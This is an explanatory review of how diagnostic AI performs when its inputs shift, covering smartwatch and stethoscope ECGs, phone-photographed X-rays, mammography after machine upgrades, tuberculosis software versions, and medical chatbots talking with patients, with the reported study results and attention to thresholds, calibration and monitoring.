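Much of this work started with a 12-lead model from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, which Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) described in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that they developed it on data from more than 44,000 patients and tested it on more than 52,000. The model detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Some of its false positives may have been early warnings, because among people whose hearts still pumped normally, those with a positive result had four times the risk of their hearts pumping weakly later.

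The same 12-lead model did worse on patients in Russia, with an AUROC of 0.82, a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 67.3%, according to figures cited by Bachtiger and colleagues. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 even though the number of leads stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for an FDA-cleared 12-lead device, which was accurate in four US health systems, although the compatibility of signal formats was a concern. Because results vary this much between hospitals, a lower score on a watch than in the original study doesn't show that the watch caused the difference.

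Mayo researchers next modified the model to use one lead and tested it on Apple Watch recordings. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI transforms smartwatch ECG signals into a diagnostic tool for heart failure*, 2,454 patients uploaded more than 125,000 recordings made wherever and whenever they liked. *From wrist to heart*, a review of portable ECGs by El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026), gives an AUROC of 0.885 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

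However, only 421 participants had an echocardiogram within 30 days of a watch recording, and only 16 had a weakly pumping heart. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.823 to 0.946, which is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 0.1 from the original 0.93. With 16 cases, each additional miss lowers sensitivity by about six percentage points. Doctors also tend to order echocardiograms for people they are worried about, so the 421 may not resemble other watch owners.

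El-Medany and colleagues describe a larger watch study, by Kwon and colleagues in 2022, with 755 patients. It combined two leads, recorded one after the other on Samsung and Apple watches, and found an AUROC of 0.934, but only about 22% or 23% of the people flagged had a heart that pumped weakly. Another group's model had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.929 on lead I from hospital machines at two sites. The watch results are therefore within the range that researchers have found with hospital equipment.

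The Eko DUO is a digital stethoscope with two electrodes that record a single-lead ECG while the doctor listens to the heart. Bachtiger and colleagues used it to test a single-lead version of the Mayo model on 1,050 patients in London, of whom 105 had a weak pump. They made one recording at each of four standard places on the chest and one with the patient holding the device between both thumbs. The AUROC was 0.75 over the aortic valve and 0.85 over the pulmonary valve, a few centimetres away. The share of recordings good enough to analyse also varied, from 81% to 93%. An evaluation of this stethoscope is therefore valid only for the chest position tested.

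At the best position, sensitivity was 84.8% and specificity 69.5%. Both figures are probably too high because the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients they used to report the results. Combining recordings from two positions raised the AUROC to 0.91, but that test included only 37 people whose hearts pumped weakly, and only 82% of patients had usable recordings from both positions.

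In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025) set their threshold on separate data. Several of them work for Eko Health, which makes the stethoscope. The team first trained a network on single leads taken from 44,959 of Mayo's hospital ECGs, without identifying the leads, so that it would depend less on the angle of the stethoscope. They then trained it further on 18,999 recordings from the stethoscope itself. On 2,960 new patients at four US health care networks, the system had an AUROC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3%.

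The stethoscope system gave no result for about 9% of recordings because the ECG signal was poor. Like the patients in Thailand whose eye photographs were rejected, these patients still need another test. If we count the unusable recordings as wrong answers and assume they were equally common in sick and healthy people, sensitivity and specificity both fall to about 70%.

Guo and colleagues' system also used the stethoscope's microphone to analyse heart sounds, which a hospital ECG does not record. In an earlier study they cite, a model using only heart sounds had an AUROC of 0.78, and one using only a single-lead ECG had 0.80. In their own test, combining the two worked better than the ECG alone. The heart sounds may therefore make up for some of the information lost by using one lead instead of twelve.

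The system's most obvious weakness is false alarms in people with an abnormal rhythm or conduction problem, who accounted for 63% of all false alarms. A better recording would not fix this. In left bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late, which widens the QRS complex whether or not the ventricle is weak. Specificity was only 28% among the 155 patients with this condition and 41% among patients with a pacemaker. Mayourian and colleagues found the same weakness in their network, whose AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64 in patients with a pacemaker that drives the ventricles. A clinic with many such patients can expect many more false alarms than the overall specificity suggests.

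### What noise does to a fixed threshold

Portable devices also pick up more noise than hospital machines, from movement, tense muscles and poor contact between skin and electrode. Khunte and colleagues separated the effect of noise from that of having fewer leads by using lead I throughout. They took 385,601 hospital ECGs from Yale, each with an echocardiogram within 15 days, and trained two networks, one standard and one trained with noise.

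The noise-trained network learned from recordings with random noise added in four frequency bands to imitate tremor, muscle activity, electrode movement and mains interference. The correct answer for each patient stayed the same, so the network could reduce its errors only by relying on patterns that remained detectable through the noise.

The test used different noise, taken from real recordings. For the portable-device version, the researchers split a 30-second recording from a KardiaMobile, a pocket-sized ECG device, into its component frequencies. They treated the strongest frequencies as the heartbeat and the rest as noise, then added that noise to the hospital ECGs at up to twice the strength of the signal.

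At the highest noise level, the standard network's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while the noise-trained network's fell only to 0.87. A clinic would also need a threshold for a positive result. The researchers had set each network's threshold to give 90% sensitivity on clean validation data, and they kept it when they added noise. The standard network's sensitivity rose from 0.91 to 0.97, but its specificity fell to 0.13.

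The published predictive values imply that about 8% of the test recordings came from patients whose hearts pumped weakly. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would include about 80 with the condition and 920 without it.

| Network and recording | Sick people found | Sick people missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 73 | 7 | 287 | 20% |
| Standard, noisy | 78 | 2 | 799 | 9% |
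| Noise-trained, clean | 74 | 6 | 298 | 20% |
| Noise-trained, noisy | 76 | 4 | 439 | 15% |

With noise, the standard network flags 877 of the 1,000 people. Flagging 877 people at random would find about 70 of the 80 sick ones, so the network finds only about eight more than chance. A clinic that acted on these results would order echocardiograms for almost everyone, which the ECG was supposed to avoid. It would diagnose five more sick people but scan 512 more healthy ones.

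Much weaker noise also caused many false alarms. When the heart signal was twice as strong as the portable-device noise, the standard network's AUROC was still 0.83, but its specificity had dropped to 0.40, which means about 550 false alarms per 1,000 people.

The AUROC also did not show which type of noise would cause the most false alarms. With noise from moving electrodes, again at twice the strength of the signal, the standard network's AUROC was 0.79, higher than the 0.72 for portable-device noise. But its specificity was lower, at 0.08, or about 850 false alarms. The electrode noise disrupted the ranking of patients less but pushed more healthy people's scores above the threshold.

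Noise training reduced the problem, but the noise-trained network's false alarms still rose by almost half, from 298 to 439. The network ranked patients nearly as well as before, so recalibration could probably remove most of the extra false alarms. Recalibrating the standard network would help less, because noise had also made its ranking much worse. To recalibrate either network, the clinic would need recordings from the new device for patients whose ejection fraction it already knew.

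To examine why noise training helps, Khunte and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of the same 1,000 ECGs with and without noise. The noisy and clean versions formed clearly separate groups in the standard network but overlapped in the noise-trained one. This suggests that the noise-trained network had learned to filter out much of the noise before scoring the patient.

Mayourian and colleagues repeated the approach with more than 70,000 patients at Boston Children's Hospital. Without noise, their standard network and their noise-trained network both had AUROCs of about 0.91 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less. With simulated noise at twice the strength of the signal, the standard network fell to 0.44, worse than guessing, while the noise-trained network stayed at 0.91. This noise seems to have hidden very little of the useful information, which suggests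 that nearly all of the standard network's drop was mismatch loss.

In both studies, though, the researchers added the noise to hospital recordings. Khunte and colleagues took their portable-device noise from a single 30-second recording, which cannot represent every wearer, movement and device. A real watch also has different electrodes and may filter the signal differently. Mayourian and colleagues say tests on recordings from wearable devices are still essential.

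Many developers discard noisy recordings instead of handling the noise. Khunte and colleagues cite a smartwatch study of atrial fibrillation that excluded 22% of patients because of poor signals. A noise-trained network could give many of those patients a result, but some results would be less reliable.

### Recordings from real watches

Jang and Lee (2025), in *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG*, tested whether progress on hospital recordings carries over to watches. They trained a network on about 151,000 hospital lead I recordings to detect hearts that pump weakly. They also had 2,441 recordings from Apple and Samsung Galaxy watches, each made within 24 hours of a hospital ECG from the same patient.

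Jang and Lee measured performance on both kinds of recording during training, which takes place in repeated rounds. On hospital data, performance improved steadily, and the results for training and test recordings moved closely together, with a correlation of at least 0.89 (1 would mean they rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 that they were unrelated). On watch recordings, performance fluctuated, and the correlation was only 0.54 for the Apple Watch and 0.69 for the Galaxy Watch.

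This matters because developers usually decide when to stop training by looking at hospital data. Khunte and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on their hospital validation set. If improvement on hospital recordings is only loosely related to improvement on watch recordings, that version may not be the best one for a watch. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested retinal models on a new camera.

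Jang and Lee's study is a conference abstract and does not give the network's accuracy on the watches. The correlation could be low even if the network's performance fluctuated but was always good. The watch test sets were also much smaller than the training set, and chance variation in a small test set lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. The result is a good reason to use watch recordings when choosing between versions of a network, but it doesn't show how many patients a watch would misdiagnose.

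The evidence that a network can move from hospital lead I to a portable device is better for heart rhythm. El-Medany and colleagues describe a network that Sangha and colleagues trained on lead I signals derived from more than 3 million hospital ECGs. On 24,808 recordings from the KardiaMobile, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for four kinds of extra beats and conduction problems. An extra beat causes a change in the recording's timing that is visible to a cardiologist, and that change may survive a switch of device better than the subtle signs of a heart that pumps weakly.

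A simpler input can also have an advantage when a model moves to a new hospital. Karabayir and Akbilgic compare the 12-lead and lead I networks at the North Carolina health system that supplied the training data and at an outside center in Tennessee that used a different company's ECG software.

| Condition | 12 leads, original site | 12 leads, outside site | Lead I, original site | Lead I, outside site |
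|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ejection fraction 40–49% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Heart failure with an ejection fraction of 50% or more | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

At the outside site, neither network lost accuracy in detecting an ejection fraction below 40%. For the other two conditions, the 12-lead network lost 0.05 and 0.07, while the lead I network lost only 0.03 and 0.01. The two networks were almost equally accurate there, so most of the benefit of the extra eleven leads was gone.

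Karabayir and Akbilgic suggest that lead I is more consistent because staff have fewer electrodes to place. They cite a finding that up to 64% of 12-lead recordings have electrode placement errors, and less experienced technicians make more of them. This explanation is plausible for the chest electrodes, but swapping the two arm electrodes also turns lead I upside down. Alternatively, the 12-lead network may have learned patterns specific to the original site's patients or equipment, since twelve leads give it more opportunity to do so. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

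Both sites recorded lead I on hospital machines, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of noise from a watch. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *AI tool detects hard-to-identify heart dysfunction from standard ECGs* (2026) announced that a model had done well with a single lead similar to those on some wearables, but noted that the researchers had not tested it on data from wearables either. El-Medany and colleagues treat results from simulated leads as proof of concept until someone repeats them on the intended device.

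### The stethoscope in general practice

Even an accurate device helps patients only if doctors use it and act on the results. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested this by randomly assigning 96 general practices in England and Wales, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive Eko stethoscopes and training. Another 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, continued as usual. Three algorithms used a 15-second recording to screen for weak pumping of the heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

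The main outcome was the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in patients' medical records over the following 12 months. This rate was 6% lower in the practices with the stethoscope than in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) had planned for enough patients to detect a rise of about a quarter, which this interval rules out. The stethoscope also made no significant difference to whether patients were diagnosed in the community or after an emergency admission.

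The doctors and nurses did not use the AI stethoscope much. The 972 clinicians who used it made 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. These covered less than 2% of the people registered at their practices, even if each examination was of a different patient. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the lead researchers as saying that it added steps to routine care and did not work well with the practices' electronic records. To get a result, a clinician had to connect the stethoscope to a smartphone app, which sent the recording to a remote server.

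With so few examinations, the trial could hardly have detected a benefit across whole practices. Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart-failure cases in the stethoscope group and 1,984 in the other group. The second figure is about 2.3 per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the 12,725 patients examined would have about 30 new diagnoses in a year. If the stethoscope had doubled that number, it would have added about 30 cases to a total of more than 1,300, or about 2%. The increase could be larger, because the examined patients were probably at higher risk than average. The trial therefore tested the effect of supplying the stethoscope more than the accuracy of its algorithms.

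In two other randomised trials, AI did increase detection. Bachtiger and colleagues cite one in which Mayo Clinic practices received the 12-lead model's results. Their patients' odds of being newly diagnosed with an ejection fraction of 50% or less were 1.32 times those in the comparison group. That model analysed an ordinary 12-lead ECG, so doctors did not have to adopt a new instrument. The review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a Nigerian trial in which an AI stethoscope doubled detection of a pregnancy-related heart muscle disease, compared with routine obstetric care. Portable devices can therefore improve diagnosis in some settings, though the Nigerian trial involved a different disease and different patients from those in British general practice.

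False alarms were common in TRICORDER too. Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, reports that about two-thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for possible heart failure did not have it. Its positive predictive value was about 33%, compared with 20% in Guo and colleagues' study. The researchers advised doctors to use it only for patients with symptoms, not for routine checks. Fewer patients in routine checks would have heart failure, so a larger share of the positive results would be false alarms.

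Heart-failure diagnoses did not rise across the practices as a whole, but supporters of the stethoscope cite a different comparison from the same trial. The manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), reports that detection of heart failure was 2.3 times as high among patients examined with the device, and detection of atrial fibrillation 3.5 times as high. It does not mention the practice-wide result.

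These figures are hard to interpret because the trial randomised practices, not patients. Within each practice, clinicians chose whom to examine, and they are more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has swollen ankles. Such patients are more likely to have heart failure and to go for further tests, whatever stethoscope the doctor uses.

Suppose a practice has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are breathless. With ordinary stethoscopes, its doctors would diagnose heart failure in 20 of the breathless patients (2%) and 45 of the other 9,000 (0.5%). The practice then receives an AI stethoscope that has no effect on detection, and the doctors use it only on the breathless patients. The detection rate will be four times as high among patients examined with the AI stethoscope as among the others, even though the doctors still diagnose 65 patients in total.

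Kelshiker and colleagues report that use of the stethoscope was independently associated with higher detection rates. Statistical adjustment can account for differences noted in the medical records, such as age or earlier illnesses, but a doctor's suspicion during a consultation often goes unrecorded. The device may well have caused some of the increase. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare similar patients with similar symptoms and randomly choose which ones the doctor examines with the AI switched on.

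## X-ray software given phone photographs or images from updated machines

Researchers have measured how diagnostic programs perform on phone photographs of X-rays and on images from X-ray machines after a software update. Anyone who gives a program a phone photograph knows that the input differs from the original file. A software update on the machine can also change the program's results, even when the new images look the same to radiologists.

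### Photographs of a screen

Doctors often photograph chest X-rays with their phones and send them to colleagues for a quick opinion. Software that could read such photographs would be useful in clinics with incompatible computer systems or X-rays printed on film. But developers usually train X-ray software on the original digital files.

*CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) presents a public collection of photographed X-rays for testing X-ray software. The team started with 10,507 X-rays from 3,000 patients at Stanford. A phone on a tripod automatically photographed each one as it appeared on a computer monitor. Between batches, the team changed conditions such as the room, the lighting and the finish of the screen. A doctor also photographed 1,000 of the X-rays by hand, varying the angle and distance.

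Photographing an X-ray adds several faults. Reflected light causes glare, which can hide part of a lung. An angled shot distorts the proportions of the chest, and an unsteady hand causes blur. Photographs of screens can also show moiré, false stripes that appear when the camera's shutter and the screen's refresh rate don't match. Phillips and colleagues also made artificial versions of these faults and had a doctor check that the altered images were still good enough for diagnosis. They warn that some alterations may mislead a model even though people can't see them.

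In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) ran eight models on iPhone photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 other patients, without adjusting the models. The models looked for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Five radiologists had established the correct answers from the original X-rays.

All eight models did significantly worse on the photographs, but the average loss was small. The main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, fell from 0.570 to 0.534. It compares yes-or-no answers with the truth and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. AUROC fell by 0.016.

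These models were unusually strong. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that they were the best eight available from 94 competition entries and that each combined between 8 and 32 networks. A single network might lose more performance on photographs.

### Worse than before, or worse than a radiologist

Three other radiologists had read the original X-rays. On the photographs, three of the eight models did significantly worse than these radiologists on average, and the other five did not differ significantly from them.

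A drop from a model's old score means that the old score no longer describes how well the model works, but it doesn't show whether the model is now worse than the doctors it might assist or replace. For an enlarged heart, the models' average coefficient had one of the largest falls, from 0.643 on the original X-rays to 0.580 on the photographs, but it was still above the radiologists' 0.566. For pleural effusion, the average fell from 0.621 to 0.571, and seven of the eight models were significantly worse than the radiologists, who scored 0.671. About half of that gap already existed on the original X-rays, so better photographs would not have closed it.

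Comparing models with clinicians also helps interpret lower scores when the patients change. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested the same models on original X-rays from another institution, where the models' coefficient for an enlarged heart was only 0.517. Radiologists also did worse there, at 0.492, which suggests the cases were harder. None of the eight models was significantly worse than the radiologists there.

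The comparison on photographs has two weaknesses. First, the radiologists read the original X-rays, so we don't know how well they would have read the photographs. A clinic needs to know this if it would otherwise send its photographs to a distant colleague. Second, the models can be modestly worse than the radiologists even when the difference isn't statistically significant. The 2021 paper reports that the eight models were on average 0.035 behind the radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.065. The 2020 paper reports a gap of 0.009, with an interval that includes zero.

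### Training on imitation photographs

Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, found a larger drop in performance than Rajpurkar and colleagues did, and a way to reverse most of it. They trained a network on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested it on photographs taken with eight phones and eight monitors. Its average AUROC for six conditions fell from 0.86 on the original files to 0.77 on the photographs. The drop may have been larger because they tested a single network on photographs from many devices, whereas Rajpurkar's team tested groups of networks on photographs from one phone model.

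The solution was retraining, not a new threshold, despite the paper's title. The researchers wrote software that added noise, blur, overexposure and moiré to ordinary X-rays, and adjusted its settings until the results resembled 175 real photographs. They then used it to alter the Boston training images and trained a new network on them. The new network had an AUROC of 0.84 on real photographs, recovering 0.07 of the 0.09 that the standard network had lost, so at least 0.07 was mismatch loss.

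The new network also did well on photographs of Stanford X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the standard network, which had scored 0.75 on the original files. Training the standard network further on 1,759 real photographs raised its score only to 0.71, probably because there were far more imitation photographs.

Retraining also made the results more consistent. A doctor photographed the same 202 X-rays with ten combinations of phone, monitor and lighting, and the researchers measured how well each network's answers agreed across the ten combinations, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the standard network and 0.85 to 0.93 for the retrained one. With the standard network, a patient's result could depend on the equipment and lighting used for the photograph.

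Both networks reduced every image, including the originals, to 320 by 320 pixels, so the experiment cannot show whether photography destroys finer detail. Kuo and colleagues say their method is not suitable for finding small lung nodules, which requires high-resolution images.

### An upgrade that radiologists did not notice

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. British screening services invite women between about 50 and 70 for one every three years, and recall those with suspicious results for further tests. Two people normally read each set of images.

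Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial program that gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1, on 55,916 past examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the manufacturer's preset threshold, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the threshold was the main problem.

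An earlier study, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, had found specificities of 89.2% to 96.1% across several sites and makes of machine, but specificity in Grampian was 52.7%. Mia's manufacturer had calibrated it on an older model from the same maker as Grampian's machines, but not on the model Grampian used.

The manufacturer then used some of the Grampian data to calculate a local threshold. When the researchers applied it, they found that the share of women Mia recalled rose abruptly on four of the five machines, at a different date on each. Mia recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the jump and 24% to 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on the mammography machine. The fifth machine had no upgrade during the study.

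The human readers' results barely changed. The first reader recalled 3.8% to 6.9% of women each month before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and found a similar share of the cancers in both periods. The manufacturer therefore set separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade. The table shows the results for the 45,444 examinations that the manufacturer had not used to set these thresholds.

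| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but led Mia to miss 21 cancers. Mia's recall rate was still above the British limit of 9%, and the manufacturer recommends using it alongside human readers. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that the screening service had missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds.

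### How image processing changes the scores

A mammography machine's software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye before radiologists see the image. AI companies mostly train their programs on these processed images because hospitals seldom keep the raw data. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* attributes the shortage of raw data to storage costs in the British health service, and notes that each manufacturer processes its images differently.

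Cancer can appear on a mammogram as tiny bright specks or a mass with spiky edges. If new processing sharpens every edge slightly, healthy tissue may look more like the patterns a network has learned to associate with cancer. A radiologist can ignore a slight change in overall sharpness, but the network's scores may rise for almost everyone, as they did with the brighter sensor in the invented screening program. In Grampian, the threshold had to rise from 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade to 0.43 for those taken after it.

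*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the Grampian upgrade as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. The exact cause is uncertain. The Aberdeen researchers call the new software version 1.8, but the audit identifies it as version 1.10, which also increased the radiation dose for small breasts and could change how the breast's edge looks.

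The audit collected settings from 498 British mammography machines, covering seven models with two to seven software versions each. Radiation doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and dose affects how grainy the images are. One clinic had processing settings found nowhere else in the survey. A program that works well at one British clinic may therefore receive noticeably different images at another.

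Google's mammography program also needed a new threshold when it moved to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a successful test on 115,973 past mammograms from five British services. The researchers then ran the program at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require recalibration.

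A new threshold is not always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. They first chose the best single threshold for all the machines, 23, and then the best one for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
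| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at the machine's own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With its own threshold, the program still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. Radiologists had found 33 of the 35 using the same machine, so most of the missed cancers must have been visible in the images. The manufacturer says most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. With only 35 cancers, the sensitivity of 77.1% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Blum and colleagues conclude that clinics may need to stop using AI on some machines.

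### Tuberculosis scores change with the software version

Tuberculosis screening programs X-ray the chests of many people and test the sputum of those whose lungs look abnormal. Many places have too few radiologists, so since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has allowed software to replace human readers for people aged 15 and over. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products are now approved.

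These products give each X-ray a score, and the screening program chooses the score at which people get a sputum test. A score of 40 means only that the version of the software in use rated the lungs as more abnormal than lungs that score 39. It is not the probability of disease, and a new version can use the scale differently.

Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions of the software on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. Sputum tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. The three versions had almost the same AUROCs (0.78, 0.79 and 0.80) but gave very different results at a threshold of 40.

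| Version | Median score | People sent for a sputum test | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 27.0% | 20 of 99 |
| 6 | 35 | 45.9% | 11 of 99 |
| 7 | 11 | 10.3% | 33 of 99 |

Matching a radiologist's sensitivity of about 80% required a threshold of 40 for version 5, 47 for version 6 and 20 for version 7. Each version probably missed more cases than the study found, because the study tested sputum only from people with symptoms or a version 5 score above 25.

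An update can also raise the scores the software assigns. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of another product on 2,708 people in Vietnam. At the old threshold, the new version would have sent 570 more people for testing and found only 17 more cases. Raising the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480 restored the original sensitivity of 90.4% and nearly restored the specificity. The new version had a slightly higher AUROC, but at this sensitivity it was no more accurate than the old one.

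Fehr and colleagues point out that manufacturers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets. A screening program therefore can't tell whether an update only makes the software faster or changes what every score means.

### Setting a threshold locally

The same version can also perform differently across populations. Past tuberculosis often leaves scars that look abnormal on an X-ray. In the Vietnamese study, the older version had an AUROC of 0.81 for people without past tuberculosis and 0.67 for people with it. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) found the same weakness in most of the products it tested. Recalibration cannot fix this, because the software often ranks these patients in the wrong order.

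The evaluation of 12 products also found that the X-ray equipment affected some of them. This is a concern for portable machines, which WHO listed in 2025 among the main advances in screening. If a screening program sets its threshold at a hospital and then takes a portable machine to villages, both the equipment and the population change, so the program can't tell which caused a change in its results.

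Some clinics may use a new product with photographs. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* notes that some tuberculosis products accept ordinary picture files. These products could therefore be usable with film X-rays, but that use was untested.

WHO found that accuracy varied substantially between settings even with the same software and threshold, and calls it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population. According to Codlin and colleagues, WHO's most thorough method is to screen people without the software at first and use their test results to choose a threshold. This is expensive because many people with normal X-rays need a sputum test. Programs can instead start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as results come in. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips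 and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical method of this type, developed during screening in a district of Manila.

The people used to set a threshold should resemble those who will later be screened. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) tested thresholds set using only early, non-invasive cancers or only invasive ones. In a normal mix of patients, these thresholds produced a false alarm rate up to 41.8% higher than expected.

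### What monitoring would catch

WHO advises tuberculosis programs to keep monitoring the software after calibration by comparing its results with human readings and sputum tests, and by tracking the share of X-rays it marks as abnormal.

Tracking the share of positive results would have revealed the effect of the mammography upgrade quickly, before anyone knew which women had cancer. Mia's monthly recall rate at least doubled on the upgraded machines. Even in a month with only about 200 women, chance would rarely move a rate of 13% by more than five percentage points. But the clinic would have needed to track each machine separately, because the upgrades took place at different times and the overall rate would have risen more gradually.

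Tracking missed cancers would have been much slower. Screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women in Grampian, so a machine that examines 1,000 women a month provides about eight cases a month, too few to tell a real decline from chance. Some missed cancers are also found only years later.

A normal share of positive results can hide a serious problem. With its own threshold, the Swiss program missed almost a quarter of the cancers on mammograms from the Philips machine, yet it flagged 8.4% of those mammograms, close to the 8.2% that radiologists had marked for discussion. A clinic that had used the program on that machine from the start would also have had no sudden change to notice.

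Monitoring can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose the South African program had moved from version 5 to version 7 and kept its threshold of 40. It would have sent about 1,000 people for sputum tests instead of 2,700, and the share of positive tests would have risen from about 3% to 6.5%. Managers might have welcomed the savings, although the software would have missed 33 known cases instead of 20. Testing a random sample of 500 people the software had cleared would not have helped much, because the program could expect to find only one or two cases with either version.

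If photographs from one phone raise some patients' scores and those from another phone lower other patients' scores, the overall share of positive results may stay the same even though individual patients get the wrong answer. Photographing a few X-rays several times with different phones would reveal these changes in score, as it did for Kuo and colleagues.

The most direct way to check a new version of the diagnostic software is to run both versions on the same stored X-rays before switching, as Fehr and colleagues did. An upgrade to the X-ray machine is harder to check because the stored images have already gone through the old processing. If a hospital kept the raw data, it could process the same examinations with the machine's old and new software and compare the diagnostic software's scores. Without the raw data, it may discover a problem only after the upgrade, and Mackenzie and colleagues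 warn that some upgrades cannot be reversed.

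## Medical chatbots moved from exam questions to patients

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. Developers often test such a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams, where about 60% is a pass. An exam question includes the relevant facts, correctly spelled, and any image it mentions, whereas patients leave facts out, make typing errors and sometimes forget to attach the photograph. Even if the model is the same, its input is different, because the patient describes the case instead of a doctor writing an exam question.

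### A written case and a conversation about it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured the effect of this change in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

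The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the NHS site. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

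| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

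The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models alone averaged 56% on this question, so a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would still often have chosen wrongly. The results for naming conditions are better evidence of how much accuracy was lost in the conversation, because the models alone were nearly perfect at that task.

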